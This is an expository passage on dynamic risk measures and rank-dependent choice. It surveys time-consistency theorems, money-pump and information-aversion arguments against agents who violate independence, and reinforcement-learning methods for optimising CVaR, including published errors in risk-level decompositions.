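The worst case is an exception because it is not Lebesgue continuous. A loss of 1 with probability 1/n converges to no loss as n grows, but its worst case remains −1. The worst case is coherent, relevant and comonotonically additive, and it is time-consistent because the minimum of several minima is the overall minimum. Delbaen's construction requires an event on which a unit bet is worth a given fraction, such as the ½ for a high draw in the table, but under the worst case every unit bet is worth 0 or 1.

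### When only the final distribution matters

Delbaen assumes comonotonic additivity. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, instead assume that the criterion's initial value depends only on the distribution of the final payoff. In their model, a new independent draw from a continuous distribution arrives at each of infinitely many steps. The criterion is also monotone, relevant and time-consistent, gives zero to a payoff of zero, and counts amounts already known at face value. They prove that a criterion meets all these conditions exactly when it is entropic, with the mean as the limiting case when its risk aversion β is 0 and the worst case when β is infinite. β can also be negative, which describes a risk-seeking agent. Only the mean and the worst case are coherent.

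A companion theorem drops the assumption that known amounts count at face value and adds strict monotonicity and continuity conditions. The criterion must then equal the sure amount that some expected utility maximiser considers as good as the lottery. Under these conditions, a time-consistent criterion that depends only on the final distribution therefore ranks lotteries by expected utility, even though the theorem does not assume independence.

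Kupper and Schachermayer show that the entropic criterion's additivity for independent payoffs follows directly from their assumptions. Suppose a payoff X resolves at the first step and an independent payoff Y at the second. After the first step, X is a known amount and Y has the same value as before, so the initial value of X + Y is the value of X plus the value of Y. This holds regardless of when X and Y resolve, because the initial value depends only on the distribution of the final payoff. Ben's rule is not additive for independent payoffs. He values one coin toss for $100 at $25, but two independent tosses at $62.50 rather than $50.

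If the criterion is also comonotonically additive, it must be the mean or the worst case, because under the other entropic criteria doubling a bet does not double its value.

The exceptions also keep their rankings in the four-state example. Each cell gives the value of X and then the value of Y.

| Criterion | At the start | Given state 1 or 2 | Given state 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12, 5.5 | 10, 1 | 14, 10 |
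| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 8.44, 4.52 | 5.66, 1 | 12.30, 10 |
| Worst case | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 8, 10 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 4, 1 | 0, 1 | 8, 10 |

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that two steps are enough for Kupper and Schachermayer's conclusion. They argue that the assumption about the final distribution is stronger than it looks, because it treats a bet that settles tomorrow like one that stays open until the end. Instead, they require only that two payoffs have the same value if they have the same distribution and information about them arrives in the same way.

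This weaker requirement allows many more criteria. For relevant, time-consistent criteria with the Fatou property, Beiglböck and colleagues show that the requirement holds exactly when the agent applies some distribution-based criterion at each step to the value at the next step. If the criterion is coherent, each step takes the lowest value over a set of mixtures of CVaRs, which is Kusuoka's representation applied step by step. Nested CVaR is therefore a legitimate time-consistent criterion if we allow the agent to care about how uncertainty resolves.

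If she uses the same criterion at every step, she does not care whether a lottery resolves early or late, as long as it resolves in a single step, because the other steps have no uncertainty to discount. Resolving a lottery over several steps can lower or raise its value. It lowers the value of X from 4 to 0 and raises that of J + K from 0.5 to 1.

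## Money pumps against agents that choose in stages

An agent who knows that news will change her ranking of two acts may pay to avoid the news. In the four-state example, she maximises CVaR at level 0.5 and values X at 4 and Y at 1. She also knows that she will prefer Y after learning which pair of states contains the true one, whichever pair it is. A dealer who also knows this can build a *money pump*, a sequence of choices in which she gives up something she could have kept for free and gains nothing in return.

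### A fee and an exchange

Suppose she owns X and the dealer announces everything in advance. If she pays him 1 now, he will leave her alone. If she doesn't, she will learn the pair for free, and he will then offer her Y in exchange for X, an offer she may decline.

A *sophisticated* agent predicts her later choices and plans around them. She sees that she will accept Y whichever pair she learns, so if she refuses to pay, she will end up with Y, which she now values at 1. If she pays, she will have X − 1, which she values at 3. She therefore pays, and in every state she ends up with 1 less than if she had refused both the fee and the exchange. She would pay any fee below 3, the difference between her initial values for X and Y.

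A *naive* agent follows the plan that now looks best and ignores that she may abandon it. A *resolute* agent adopts the same plan and carries it out regardless. Here the best plan is to keep X in states 1 and 2 and to take Y in states 3 and 4. The three agents start with the same values but get different payoffs.

| Way of choosing | Pays the fee? | Payoffs in states 1 to 4 | Initial value of these payoffs |
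|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | no | (1, 1, 10, 10) | 1 |
| Sophisticated | yes | (−1, 19, 7, 19) | 3 |
| Resolute | no | (0, 20, 10, 10) | 5 |

The naive agent does worst by her initial values, but this is not a money pump, because Y pays more than X in states 1 and 3. The dealer needs a different schedule to take money from her for certain. She starts with Y + 0.5, worth 1.5, and he offers her X for it. She accepts, because her best plan, worth 5, begins with X. After the news she prefers Y whichever pair she has learned, so she swaps X for Y. She now has 0.5 less in every state than she started with. The same two exchanges would work with Y plus any amount below 3. The sophisticated agent refuses the first exchange, because she predicts it would leave her with Y.

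Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show that these two schedules work against any foreseen reversal of this kind. Even if the agent will only be indifferent between X and Y after the news, the dealer can start her with X less a small amount, so that she will then prefer Y.

### What the argument assumes

The step from the reversal to the sophisticated agent's loss depends on five premises.

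- Her ranking reverses whatever she learns, and she foresees this.
- A small enough fee does not change her preference between two acts.
- At each choice, she goes by her current preferences among the options that are still open.
- She predicts her own later choices.
- If an agent knowingly pays for something she could have kept for free, her preferences are irrational.

An agent who applies CVaR again at every stage avoids the reversal by giving up indifference to staging. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, regards such agents, whom Uzi Segal studied in the early 1990s, as safe from the usual normative objections. But they can still pay for something that does not improve their final payoffs. If the dealer offers, for a fee of 1, to reveal the state all at once instead of revealing the pair first, the stage-by-stage agent values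 the offer at 3 and X without it at 0. She pays even if nobody will ever offer her an exchange. Anyone defending her choice has to accept that the timing of news can be worth paying for in itself.

The premise about fees seems harmless, although it excludes an agent that uses one consideration only to break ties between otherwise equal acts. Such an agent would pay nothing to satisfy that consideration. If the smallest coin is too large a fee, *Money-Pump Arguments* suggests that the dealer can charge a small chance of losing that coin instead.

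Predicting later choices is more contentious, because reasoning backwards from the last choice often requires an agent to trust herself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected to that assumption in the 1980s. The dealer's schedule does not require it, since no further choice follows the payment. If refusing the fee were rational, the agent would reach the later choice without having made a mistake, so she would still choose rationally and take Y. Knowing this, she would rather pay, which contradicts the assumption that refusing is rational.

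Most defenders of rank-dependent choice reject either the premise about current preferences or the premise about irrationality. We first consider how many agents the argument covers, then turn to their reasons.

### From any violation of independence to a loss

A pump can work even if the agent reverses her ranking after only one of the two pieces of news. Gustafsson's general argument starts from three lotteries A, B and C and a probability p. The agent prefers A to B, but she prefers "B with probability p, otherwise C" to "A with probability p, otherwise C". These preferences violate independence.

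For the agent with CVaR at level 0.5, let A be a sure 1, B an even chance of 20 or nothing, and C a sure 10, with p = ½. She values A at 1 and B at 0, but she values the mixture of B and C at 5 and the mixture of A and C at 1. Suppose she owns the mixture of B and C, and a dealer offers to leave her alone for a fee of 1. If she refuses and the mixing event gives her B, he will offer her A for it, and she knows that she would accept. Refusing therefore leaves her with the mixture of A and C, worth 1, whereas paying leaves her with the mixture of B and C minus the fee, worth 4. She therefore pays the dealer to keep a mixture she already owns.

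An agent violates independence less sharply if it prefers A to B but is indifferent between the two mixtures. To pump such an agent, Gustafsson lowers the payoffs of A by little enough that the agent still prefers A to B. He assumes that this makes the mixture with A worse, so the agent now strictly prefers the mixture with B and the pump works as before. CVaR violates this assumption because it ignores some changes in the better outcomes. But an agent who maximises CVaR is already open to the pump, as the numbers above show.

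Gustafsson gives a separate money pump for the Allais choices, in which the agent takes a sure $1 million in one pair and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other. A fair coin decides which choice she faces, and in each case she starts with the option she likes less. She can pay two small fees to exchange it for the one she prefers, or pay one fee before the coin lands to cancel the offers.

She knows that she would make either exchange. Fees aside, making both gives her the same overall chances as making neither: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. Before the toss, she therefore expects the exchanges to cost her two fees and bring no improvement, so she pays one fee to cancel them, although she could have declined them for free. The argument assumes that she considers only the overall chances of each payoff and prefers to pay less. Both assumptions hold for a rank-dependent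 agent with a strictly increasing weighting function.

These agents use foresight, whereas Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, had considered agents who accept any exchange they like at the time. In his model, an outsider resolves a lottery in stages and offers replacements between the stages. If the agent satisfies independence, these exchanges never leave her with a lottery that her original one stochastically dominates. If she violates it, the outsider can take money from her in at least one risky starting position, with no chance of paying out.

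His construction uses two lotteries F and G that the agent considers equally good, although she prefers "G or H" to "F or H" when H has the same probability in both. She starts with "F or H" and pays a small fee to exchange it for "G or H". If she then learns that she will get G, the outsider offers to replace G less the fee with F less a slightly smaller amount, and she accepts. She again has "F or H", less a deduction in every state. The outsider must be able to observe how her starting risk turns out, so that he can pay her F in exactly the states in which she would have received it.

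In Green's result, however, an agent who starts with a sure amount is safe if her preferences are *quasi-convex*, meaning that no probability mixture of two lotteries is better than both. Otherwise, the outsider can lead her from some sure amount to something worse.

This condition separates cautious rank-dependent agents from adventurous ones. Rank-dependent utility adds up the steps from each utility level to the next, each multiplied by w(p), where p is the chance of reaching at least the higher level. In a mixture, p is the average of the chances in the parts, so if w is convex, as it is for Ben and for CVaR, the mixture is worth no more than the average value of its parts. When a stage resolves, the average value of what the agent may hold next is therefore at least the value of what she held before, and the exchanges she accepts can only raise it. If she starts with a sure amount, the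 average utility of her final payoffs is at least the utility of that amount, so she can't lose in every state.

An agent who values a lottery by the average of the better of two draws has no such protection. Suppose she has $81 and the dealer offers to trade it for a lottery on two coins. If the first lands heads, she gets $75. If it lands tails, the second coin decides between $100 and nothing. The better of two draws from this lottery averages $81.25, so she accepts. If the first coin lands tails, the remaining lottery is worth $75 to her, and she sells it for $75.01. Either way, she ends up with about $75 instead of the $81 she started with.

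Green concluded that exploitation gives a strong argument for quasi-convex preferences but only a qualified one for independence, because the cautious agent loses money only from certain risky positions. This limit is reassuring if such positions are rare, but less so for someone who always holds some risk, as an investor does.

In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) compared two responses to the Allais and Ellsberg problems, dropping independence and dropping the requirement that an agent be able to rank all options, by how agents fare when they choose in stages. As Elga and Gustafsson summarise his result, an agent who keeps the complete ranking and obeys stochastic dominance and a continuity condition, but violates independence, can make a series of choices that leaves her with a lottery she initially ranked below one she could have guaranteed.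 Seidenfeld took this as a reason to drop the complete ranking instead, but Gustafsson argues that agents with incomplete preferences are open to money pumps too.

### Refusing free information

The sophisticated agent is willing to pay because it is averse to information, which is strange even when there is no fee. Wakker (1988) showed in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that every violation of independence leads to a choice in which the agent refuses free information.

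Suppose the agent with CVaR at level 0.5 must choose between the mixture with B and the mixture with A, and someone offers to tell her first whether the mixing event has occurred. If she declines, she chooses the mixture with B, worth 5. If she accepts, she will choose A over B if the event has occurred and receive C otherwise, which amounts to the mixture with A, worth 1, so she prefers not to know. An agent who maximises expected utility never has this reason to refuse, so Wakker proposes that under a theory of rational choice, agents should always welcome free information.

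People can have ordinary reasons for not wanting to know something. In a comment on Wakker's paper, David Kelsey imagined a person who may carry a gene that would kill her at about 40. She refuses a test because she does not want to live with a death sentence, even if the result would not affect any of her decisions. Wakker replied that the knowledge then changes how good her life is, so her utilities before and after the test differ. His argument covers only news that is free and leaves her desires unchanged. Both conditions hold for the rank-dependent agent, who avoids the news only because of the choice it would lead her to make.

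Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, pointed out that the result requires a single event to decide both mixtures. Suppose a separate coin decides each one. If she learns how both landed, she can pick whichever mixture gives her the sure 10, so she gets 10 with probability ¾ and otherwise takes the sure 1. Her CVaR at level 0.5 is then 5.5, compared with 5 without the news, so she accepts the news. A violation of independence therefore guarantees only that she would refuse free information in some situation.

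Wakker also considered whether he had assumed what he set out to prove. He requires the agent only to foresee her later choice, not to agree with it in advance. Requiring agreement would assume dynamic consistency, which nearly amounts to independence. He acknowledges that the argument may still look circular, because he would treat any apparent exception as a sign that the news had changed something besides the agent's information.

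### Agents who have no single probability

The pumps so far use known probabilities. Elga and Gustafsson instead start from the Ellsberg pattern and assume very little about how the agent represents her uncertainty.

Let H be a proposition about which she has clear evidence, and U one about which her evidence is ambiguous. A bet on a proposition pays a prize if it is true, and a bet against it pays the same prize if it is false. An ambiguity-averse agent may have two preferences:

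- She prefers a bet on H to a bet on U.
- She prefers a bet against H to a bet against U.

With Ellsberg's urns, H could be "the ball from urn A is red" and U could be "the ball from urn B is red". Under the earlier capacities of 0.5 and 0.4, a bet that pays $10 if it wins is worth $5 on either colour from urn A and $4 on either colour from urn B.

The main assumption, *Learning Elimination*, is that payoffs in states the agent has ruled out no longer affect her preferences. This is in effect consequentialism stated for acts. It differs from Savage's sure-thing principle, which concerns her preferences before she learns anything. Many theories that reject the sure-thing principle are compatible with Learning Elimination. The proof also assumes that her preferences remain complete and transitive as she learns.

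Suppose now that she will learn whether H and U have the same truth value. Her two initial preferences guarantee that she considers both answers possible. If she learns that they do, she is indifferent between the bets on H and U, because they pay the same, and indifferent between the bets against them for the same reason.

If H and U differ, a bet on H pays exactly when a bet against U does, and a bet on U pays exactly when a bet against H does. Suppose that after learning that they differ, she would prefer the bet against H to the bet against U. By Learning Elimination, she would then also prefer the bet on U to the bet on H. So she would find the bet on U at least as good as the bet on H whether she learns that H and U agree or that they differ, although she prefers the bet on H at the start. Suppose instead that after learning that they differ, she would find the bet against U at least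 as good as the bet against H. She would also find it at least as good after learning that they agree, although she prefers the bet against H at the start. By completeness, one of these two cases must hold, so her ranking must reverse for one of the two pairs of bets.

The dealer can use this in the urn example. Suppose that the agent treats the two colours alike, so that once she learns whether the two balls have the same colour, she values a bet on red from A and a bet on red from B equally. She starts with a $10 bet on red from A and a debt of 25 cents, together worth $4.75 to her. The dealer will tell her whether the colours match, then offer to swap her bet for one on red from B and cancel the debt. She would accept, because the bets will seem equally good and the debt will be gone. At the start, though, the bet on B is worth only $4 to her. If the dealer offers to leave in return for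 another 25 cents, she pays, because her original bet minus both amounts is worth $4.50 to her.

Elga and Gustafsson's argument applies to ambiguity-averse agents who use Choquet expected utility. They intend it to cover future theories too, because it does not depend on any formula for ambiguous beliefs. They extend it to ambiguity-seeking agents by swapping the roles of H and U.

It does not apply to agents who maximise rank-dependent utility with a single probability P and a single weighting function w. As with Ellsberg's urns, such an agent could have both preferences only if H were both more likely and less likely than U. Ben and the agent who maximises CVaR therefore never have both preferences, and a critic needs the money pump for independence to show that they can lose money.

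### Letting past risks count

Mark Machina argued in 1989 that the money pump treats the rank-dependent agent as if she were already an expected utility maximiser. It assumes that, at the later choice, she ignores the risks she has faced and evaluates what remains as if she were starting again. But she never accepted that the value of one part of a gamble is independent of the rest, and Machina saw no reason for her to accept this partway through.

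On Machina's account, an agent who has learned that the state is 1 or 2 keeps X, because she still takes into account the 10 she would have received in states 3 and 4. Her preference has not reversed, so she refuses to pay the dealer's fee. Machina gives up the premise that only the options still open matter, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, and he must also reject Learning Elimination. His agent still does what she prefers at every step.

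Machina's best-known illustration, which Etchart-Vincent retells, is about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin asks for another toss, since his mother has just said that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance.

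Her refusal is clearly reasonable, but Gustafsson denies that it supports Machina. The mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. If we describe the outcomes fully, the mother's preferences need not depend on any part of the past that does not affect those outcomes. This reply explains the example without Machina's theory. It also makes it harder to defend the agent who maximises CVaR, because she cares only about money, and the 10 she might have received in another state does not affect the money she can still get. She has to maintain that a risk she has already faced is itself a reason for choosing one way now.

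This way of choosing also takes a lot of work. Irving LaValle, in a comment on Wakker's paper, pointed out that without independence an agent can't replace the later part of a decision tree with a single value. To trust its ranking of the first steps, the agent would need a tree that covered everything it cares about in the future. The extra work is a reason against recommending these preferences to anyone who has to calculate, though it doesn't show that the preferences are irrational.

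### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen's defence, in his 1990 book, is resolute choice. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes McClennen's resolute agent as letting her evaluation at the start settle her later choices. She plans to keep X in states 1 and 2 and does so, even though she would prefer Y if she were choosing afresh. This defence does not require past risks to change what she would otherwise prefer. Buchak also appeals to resolute choice in *Risk and Rationality* to answer the charge that her risk-averse agents do badly when choices come in stages.

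The sophisticated agent would pay up to 3 to avoid the dealer's news, but the resolute agent would pay up to 1 to get it, because the news lets her replace X, worth 4, with her mixed plan, worth 5.

McClennen argued that a person's earlier and later selves both have reason to cooperate. This example partly supports him, because at the later stage the resolute agent is better off than if she had paid the fee, whatever she learns about the state. If the state is 1 or 2, she holds X, which is then worth 0, while the sophisticated agent who paid the fee holds X − 1, worth −1. If the state is 3 or 4, she holds Y, worth 10, while the sophisticated agent holds X − 1, worth 7.

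Gustafsson replies that this comparison no longer matters when the time comes to act. In states 1 and 2, her alternative to keeping X is Y, which is worth 1, rather than X − 1. Her plan was meant to avoid the fee, and she has already avoided it. He thinks that if she prefers Y, all things considered, it is irrational to choose X. On his reading, Buchak defends this version of resolute choice, in which the agent follows the plan even though she prefers not to.

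Other versions avoid this conflict between choice and preference, but each has a problem. In one, the agent's preferences change when she adopts the plan, so that she later prefers to keep X. Gustafsson answers that if she has to adopt new preferences to escape the pump, something was wrong with the old ones. In another, adopting the plan leaves her unable to deviate from it, like Ulysses tied to the mast. But people who make plans can ordinarily still break them. If she could bind herself, that would be a further option at the start, and the dealer could choose a situation in which it was unavailable or too expensive.

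The agent could also care about keeping to her plan, so that "X, as planned" is a better outcome for her than "Y, against the plan". Her choice then agrees with her preferences, and the dealer has misdescribed her options. Gustafsson considers this preference irrational, because having adopted a plan gives her no reason to follow it once her reasons for adopting it have lapsed. He also rejects a special aversion to being money-pumped, which he compares to worrying about sunk costs.

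Gustafsson acknowledges that these replies restrict what an agent may rationally care about, whereas a purely formal theory of choice would not. This weakens the pump as an argument against Buchak. She holds that an agent may decide how much weight to give the worst case, and a reader who agrees may see no reason to forbid the agent from valuing steadiness too. Gustafsson's strongest reply is to the agent who does not claim to value steadiness and simply acts against her current preferences.

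Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness. He suggests that an action's rationality is settled at the point of choice, not by how well the whole sequence turns out. A critic of rank-dependent choice needs a stronger conclusion, because if rationality merely permits resoluteness, a rank-dependent agent can still rationally keep X and her money.

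People may not be able to be resolute. Etchart-Vincent cites experiments from 1998 and 2000 in which people mostly ignored outcomes they could no longer receive and failed to carry out their original plans. She considers resolute choice the better ideal but sophisticated choice the more realistic description. In practice, then, people with rank-dependent preferences may end up paying the dealer's fee, even if McClennen is right about what they ought to do.

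### Whether paying is a mistake

The sophisticated agent could accept all the other premises and deny that she has done anything irrational. She could not obtain X by refusing the fee, because her later self would have exchanged it. Of the results she could bring about, X − 1 was the best. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein claimed in 2009 that sophisticated choice allows ambiguity-averse agents to avoid choosing dominated acts. Elga and Gustafsson's pump is a counterexample if we compare her final act with everything that some sequence of her own choices would have produced, but not if we compare it only with what she could make herself do.

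Gustafsson agrees that her first choice is rational given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences. Nothing prevents her from keeping X except that she will stop wanting to.

People often pay to restrict their own later choices, and nobody thinks the worse of them for it. Lotito recounts Peter Hammond's 1976 example of a person who would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, but who knows that she would become addicted. She does best to refuse it altogether, because the drug would produce a faulty preference later. The agent who maximises CVaR can't defend her payment in this way, since she applies the same rule before and after the news and nothing has impaired her judgement in between. She has to say that a rule can be right at both times even though it recommends opposite choices. That position is coherent, but to hold it she must give up the idea that a rational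 agent with unchanged tastes should approve of her own foreseeable choices.

Rabinowicz raises a more general doubt about whether exploitability proves irrationality, comparing money pumps with bets against people who violate *Reflection*, the principle that your present probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. Someone who expects to overrate her driving after a few drinks reasonably violates it, yet a bookmaker who can keep offering her bets may be able to profit. The comparison shows that a sure loss does not always imply a fault in the agent's present attitudes. The critic must therefore explain why the rank-dependent agent's loss is a sign of irrationality when the drinker's is not. The most plausible explanation is that the rank-dependent agent expects no lapse in judgement.

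Etchart-Vincent doubts that money pumps matter much in practice, because competition between dealers should drive the fee towards zero and a victim who notices what is happening will stop trading. Neither point affects the argument about preferences. The sophisticated agent knows the whole schedule from the beginning and pays only once, so there is no series of losses for her to notice. She can also pay this kind of fee without a dealer. A buyer does so when she accepts a worse price today because she knows that next week's report would change her mind, and no competitor can bid that fee down.

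## How reinforcement learning optimises rank-dependent criteria

Whether a trained agent will pay the dealer's fee depends on how it makes its later choices, which the training method determines. When the designer asks for a high CVaR, the agent may follow a fixed plan, abandon its plans as new information arrives, or rank options by a criterion the designer didn't intend. The methods differ because most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which does not hold for static CVaR.

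### Why the Bellman equation fails

The four-state example becomes a small Markov decision process if we treat the first piece of news as a random move. The program reaches situation A (states 1 and 2) or situation B (states 3 and 4), each with probability ½, and then picks X or Y.

| Situation | X pays | Y pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 20 | 1 |
| B | 8 or 20 | 10 |

A Bellman algorithm works backwards and stores one value and one best action for each situation. At level 0.5, it stores Y for both A and B, which gives a static CVaR of 1. Taking X in A and Y in B would give 5, but the algorithm misses this plan because it computes the value of A without using the rewards in B.

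Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step, and it finds the best policy only if the ranking of continuations depends neither on the other branches nor on the rewards already received. The first condition is independence. Among expected-utility criteria, only the mean and the entropic criterion meet the second. Alexandre Marthe, Aurélien Garivier and Claire Vernade proved in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that, for a fixed number of undiscounted steps and under a continuity condition, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only these criteria. Learning the whole distribution of returns does not remove this limit. A designer who wants CVaR must therefore add information to the state, change the criterion, or search for a policy without a Bellman equation.

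### Carrying a target forward

Once the target c in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is fixed, the program only has to minimise an ordinary expectation, the expected amount by which the return falls short of c. It can therefore work backwards as long as it keeps track of how much of the target remains.

Let L(s, c) be the lowest expected shortfall that the program can achieve from state s when its remaining rewards have to reach c. At the end of the run, L(s, c) = max(c, 0). Before that,

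L(s, c) = the minimum over actions b of Σ T(s′ | s, b) · L(s′, c − R(s, b)).

Each reward reduces the remaining target. With discounting, the program also divides the remaining target by γ at each step and multiplies the later shortfall by γ. After computing L, it picks the starting target c that maximises c − L(s₀, c)/a. The results for the four-state example at level 0.5 follow.

| Starting target c | Best choice in A | Best choice in B | c minus twice the expected shortfall |
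|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | either | 1 |
| 5 | X | either | 2.5 |
| 10 | X | Y | 5 |
| 15 | X | X | 4 |

A target of 10 gives the best policy and its correct value.

The resulting agent is resolute. In A it takes X, although an agent that calculated CVaR afresh would take Y. It can follow its plan without acting against its current preferences, because after the start it minimises its expected shortfall below a fixed target, which is a form of expected utility. Its consistency depends on remembering the target. If someone restarted it in A with a newly calculated target, it would choose Y.

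Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a method of this kind in 2011. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Hau, Delage and colleagues confirm that such methods are correct but note that researchers have considered them inefficient. The target can take any real value, so even a problem with few states requires a value function over a continuous range. Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues combined the idea with distributional learning in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). Their programs keep a running record of past rewards, called a stock, which lets them maximise CVaR and other criteria that dynamic programming could not otherwise handle.

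### Splitting the risk level

A second method tracks the risk level instead of the target, which is attractive because the level always lies between 0 and 1. It starts from the description of CVaR as a worst-case expectation. Suppose the next state is s with probability p(s). Then

CVaR of X at level a = the minimum over q of Σ q(s) · (CVaR of X given s, at level a·q(s)/p(s)),

where q is a probability distribution over next states with q(s) ≤ p(s)/a. The minimisation shifts probability towards bad successor states. A successor that receives more weight also gets a higher level, which means that less caution remains for the steps after it.

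For the best policy in the four-state example, the minimum puts a weight of ½ on each situation, so the level stays at 0.5 in both. X in A is then worth 0 and Y in B is worth 10, which average to the correct value of 5. Hau and colleagues give a short proof that the formula is exact for any fixed policy like this one, whose actions don't depend on q.

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues used the formula to search for the best policy. Their algorithm stores a value for each combination of state and risk level, and picks the best action for each. Many later papers used the algorithm, including some on motion planning for automated vehicles. Researchers generally accepted that it would find the optimal policy if the grid of risk levels was fine enough.

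Hau and colleagues disproved this with an example that has two equally likely starting states and a risk level of 0.5. In s₂ the program receives 10. In s₁ it can choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The table shows the sum in the formula for several values of q(s₁), which here is also the risk level in s₁.

| Weight on s₁ | Gamble in s₁ | Sure 0 in s₁ | Better of the two |
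|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The CVaR of each policy is its lowest value across the weights, which is −14 for the gamble and 0 for the sure payoff. Randomising between the two actions does not raise the CVaR above 0, so 0 is the best achievable. The algorithm instead picks the better action for each weight and then takes the minimum of the last column, which is 4, a value that no policy achieves.

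The error comes from reversing the order of a maximum and a minimum. In the true problem, the program chooses an action in s₁, and the minimisation then finds the worst weight for that action. The algorithm instead lets the action depend on the weight. When the weight moves to 1, the worst case for the sure payoff, the algorithm switches to the gamble. A finer grid doesn't remove the error, because 4 is the exact solution of the equation the algorithm solves. The same reversal overstates the value of the best policy in the four-state example, giving about 5.26 instead of 5.

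Hau and colleagues give a second example in which the algorithm returns the wrong policy as well as an inflated value. The example has two equally likely starting states, one of which offers three actions. At level 0.5, the algorithm reports a value of 100 and returns a policy whose CVaR is 0, while the best policy has a CVaR of 50. Increasing one reward makes the gap in CVaR between the two policies arbitrarily large, and adjusting the example produces a failure at any level strictly between 0 and 1.

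### Why the levels contradict each other

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the second failure by evaluating the policy that the algorithm returns. In this method, the risk level both records how far the worst case has shifted the probabilities and guides the policy's actions.

In state s₁ of the worked example, the returned policy takes action a₂ if the level is at most 0.5 and a₁ if it is higher. The algorithm finds that the minimum is reached with the first move's probabilities unchanged, so the level in s₁ stays at 0.5 and the agent takes a₂. But once the agent takes a₂, every run through s₁ ends worse than every run through s₂. The worst half of the outcomes then consists entirely of runs through s₁, so the true worst case doubles the probability of s₁. Doubling it raises the level in s₁ to 1, where the policy takes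 a₁ instead. The algorithm therefore never considers the true worst case, which combines a₂ with a level of 1.

Godbout and Durand prove that, for deterministic policies in general, the algorithm's value is never below the policy's true CVaR. The two are equal exactly when some assignment of levels to histories reproduces a true worst case, shifts probability by an allowed amount at each step, and makes the policy take the actions it actually took. If actions depend only on the current state, the last condition always holds, which is why the formula works for evaluating such policies.

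They also show that a single policy with the risk level as an input cannot always be optimal for every starting level, contrary to what Chow and colleagues expected. In the same example, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach s₁ at level 0.5 but take three different actions there. Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each level of interest. A policy that takes the remaining target as its input avoids this conflict. The table of values L does not depend on the level, so the same table works for every level, each with its own starting target.

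### Value-at-risk and entropic value-at-risk

Splitting the level does work for value-at-risk. Hau and colleagues define value-at-risk as the highest return z such that the chance of falling below z is at most a, which differs from the usual lower quantile only when the quantile isn't unique. To achieve z, the program can divide its permitted probability of failure among the successor states in any way.

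In the four-state example with a = 0.25, if the program assigns all the permitted failure to A, it can fail there half the time. X in A then meets any target up to 20, Y in B always yields 10, and the plan's value-at-risk is 10. If the program assigns all the permitted failure to B, it can guarantee only 1 in A. The program chooses both the split and the actions to maximise the result, so the order of the two steps doesn't matter. For CVaR, the order can matter because the program still chooses the actions to maximise the result, but the split is part of a worst case and minimises it.

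Decomposition works less well for entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) than for CVaR. Hau and colleagues show that an EVaR decomposition from 2022 gives the wrong value even for a fixed policy. In their example, the return is 1 or 0 with equal probability and the level is 0.75. The decomposition gives 1/3, which is the CVaR, but the correct EVaR is about 0.14. They give a correct formula for evaluating a policy, but it also fails when an algorithm uses it to choose one.

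### Nested criteria

A designer can keep the Bellman equation by changing the objective. If ρ is a one-step criterion such as CVaR, the nested objective satisfies

V(s) = the maximum over actions b of ρ(R(s, b) + V(s′)).

This is the usual equation with ρ in place of the mean. An agent trained this way no longer ranks policies by the CVaR of their total return. Because its preference has changed, it is neither resolute nor naive.

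The practical difficulty is estimating ρ, because a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of a mean but almost no information about a tail. Coache and Jaimungal train two neural networks, one to estimate the values and one to choose the actions, and simulate many extra transitions from every state the program visits. This takes a lot of computation in a simulator and is often impossible in a real market or a medical trial.

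Coache and colleagues later removed the need for the extra transitions by using a *scoring function*, a loss whose average is lowest when the estimate is correct. Squared error, for example, is a scoring function for the mean. They constructed scoring functions for CVaR and a class of related criteria, so the network can learn from complete runs alone. They also proved that large enough networks can approximate the nested value as closely as desired, and tested the method on statistical arbitrage and portfolio allocation.

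Applying CVaR at every step can make an agent extremely cautious, because the caution accumulates. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes an agent that does this at level 0.1. It can accept a certain loss of 4, or take a route on which three unlucky moves in a row, each with probability 0.1, lead to a loss of 5. The nested criterion treats the worst tenth of outcomes at each step as certain, so it values the route at −5. The agent therefore accepts the loss of 4 to avoid at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5.

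### Greedy choice with distorted quantiles

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return after each action, usually as a list of quantiles. A designer can easily weight these quantiles by the derivative of a weighting function and have the program pick the action with the highest weighted sum. Researchers have used this method since 2018 to make agents cautious. The program applies the static criterion to the remaining return at every step, always with the same risk level.

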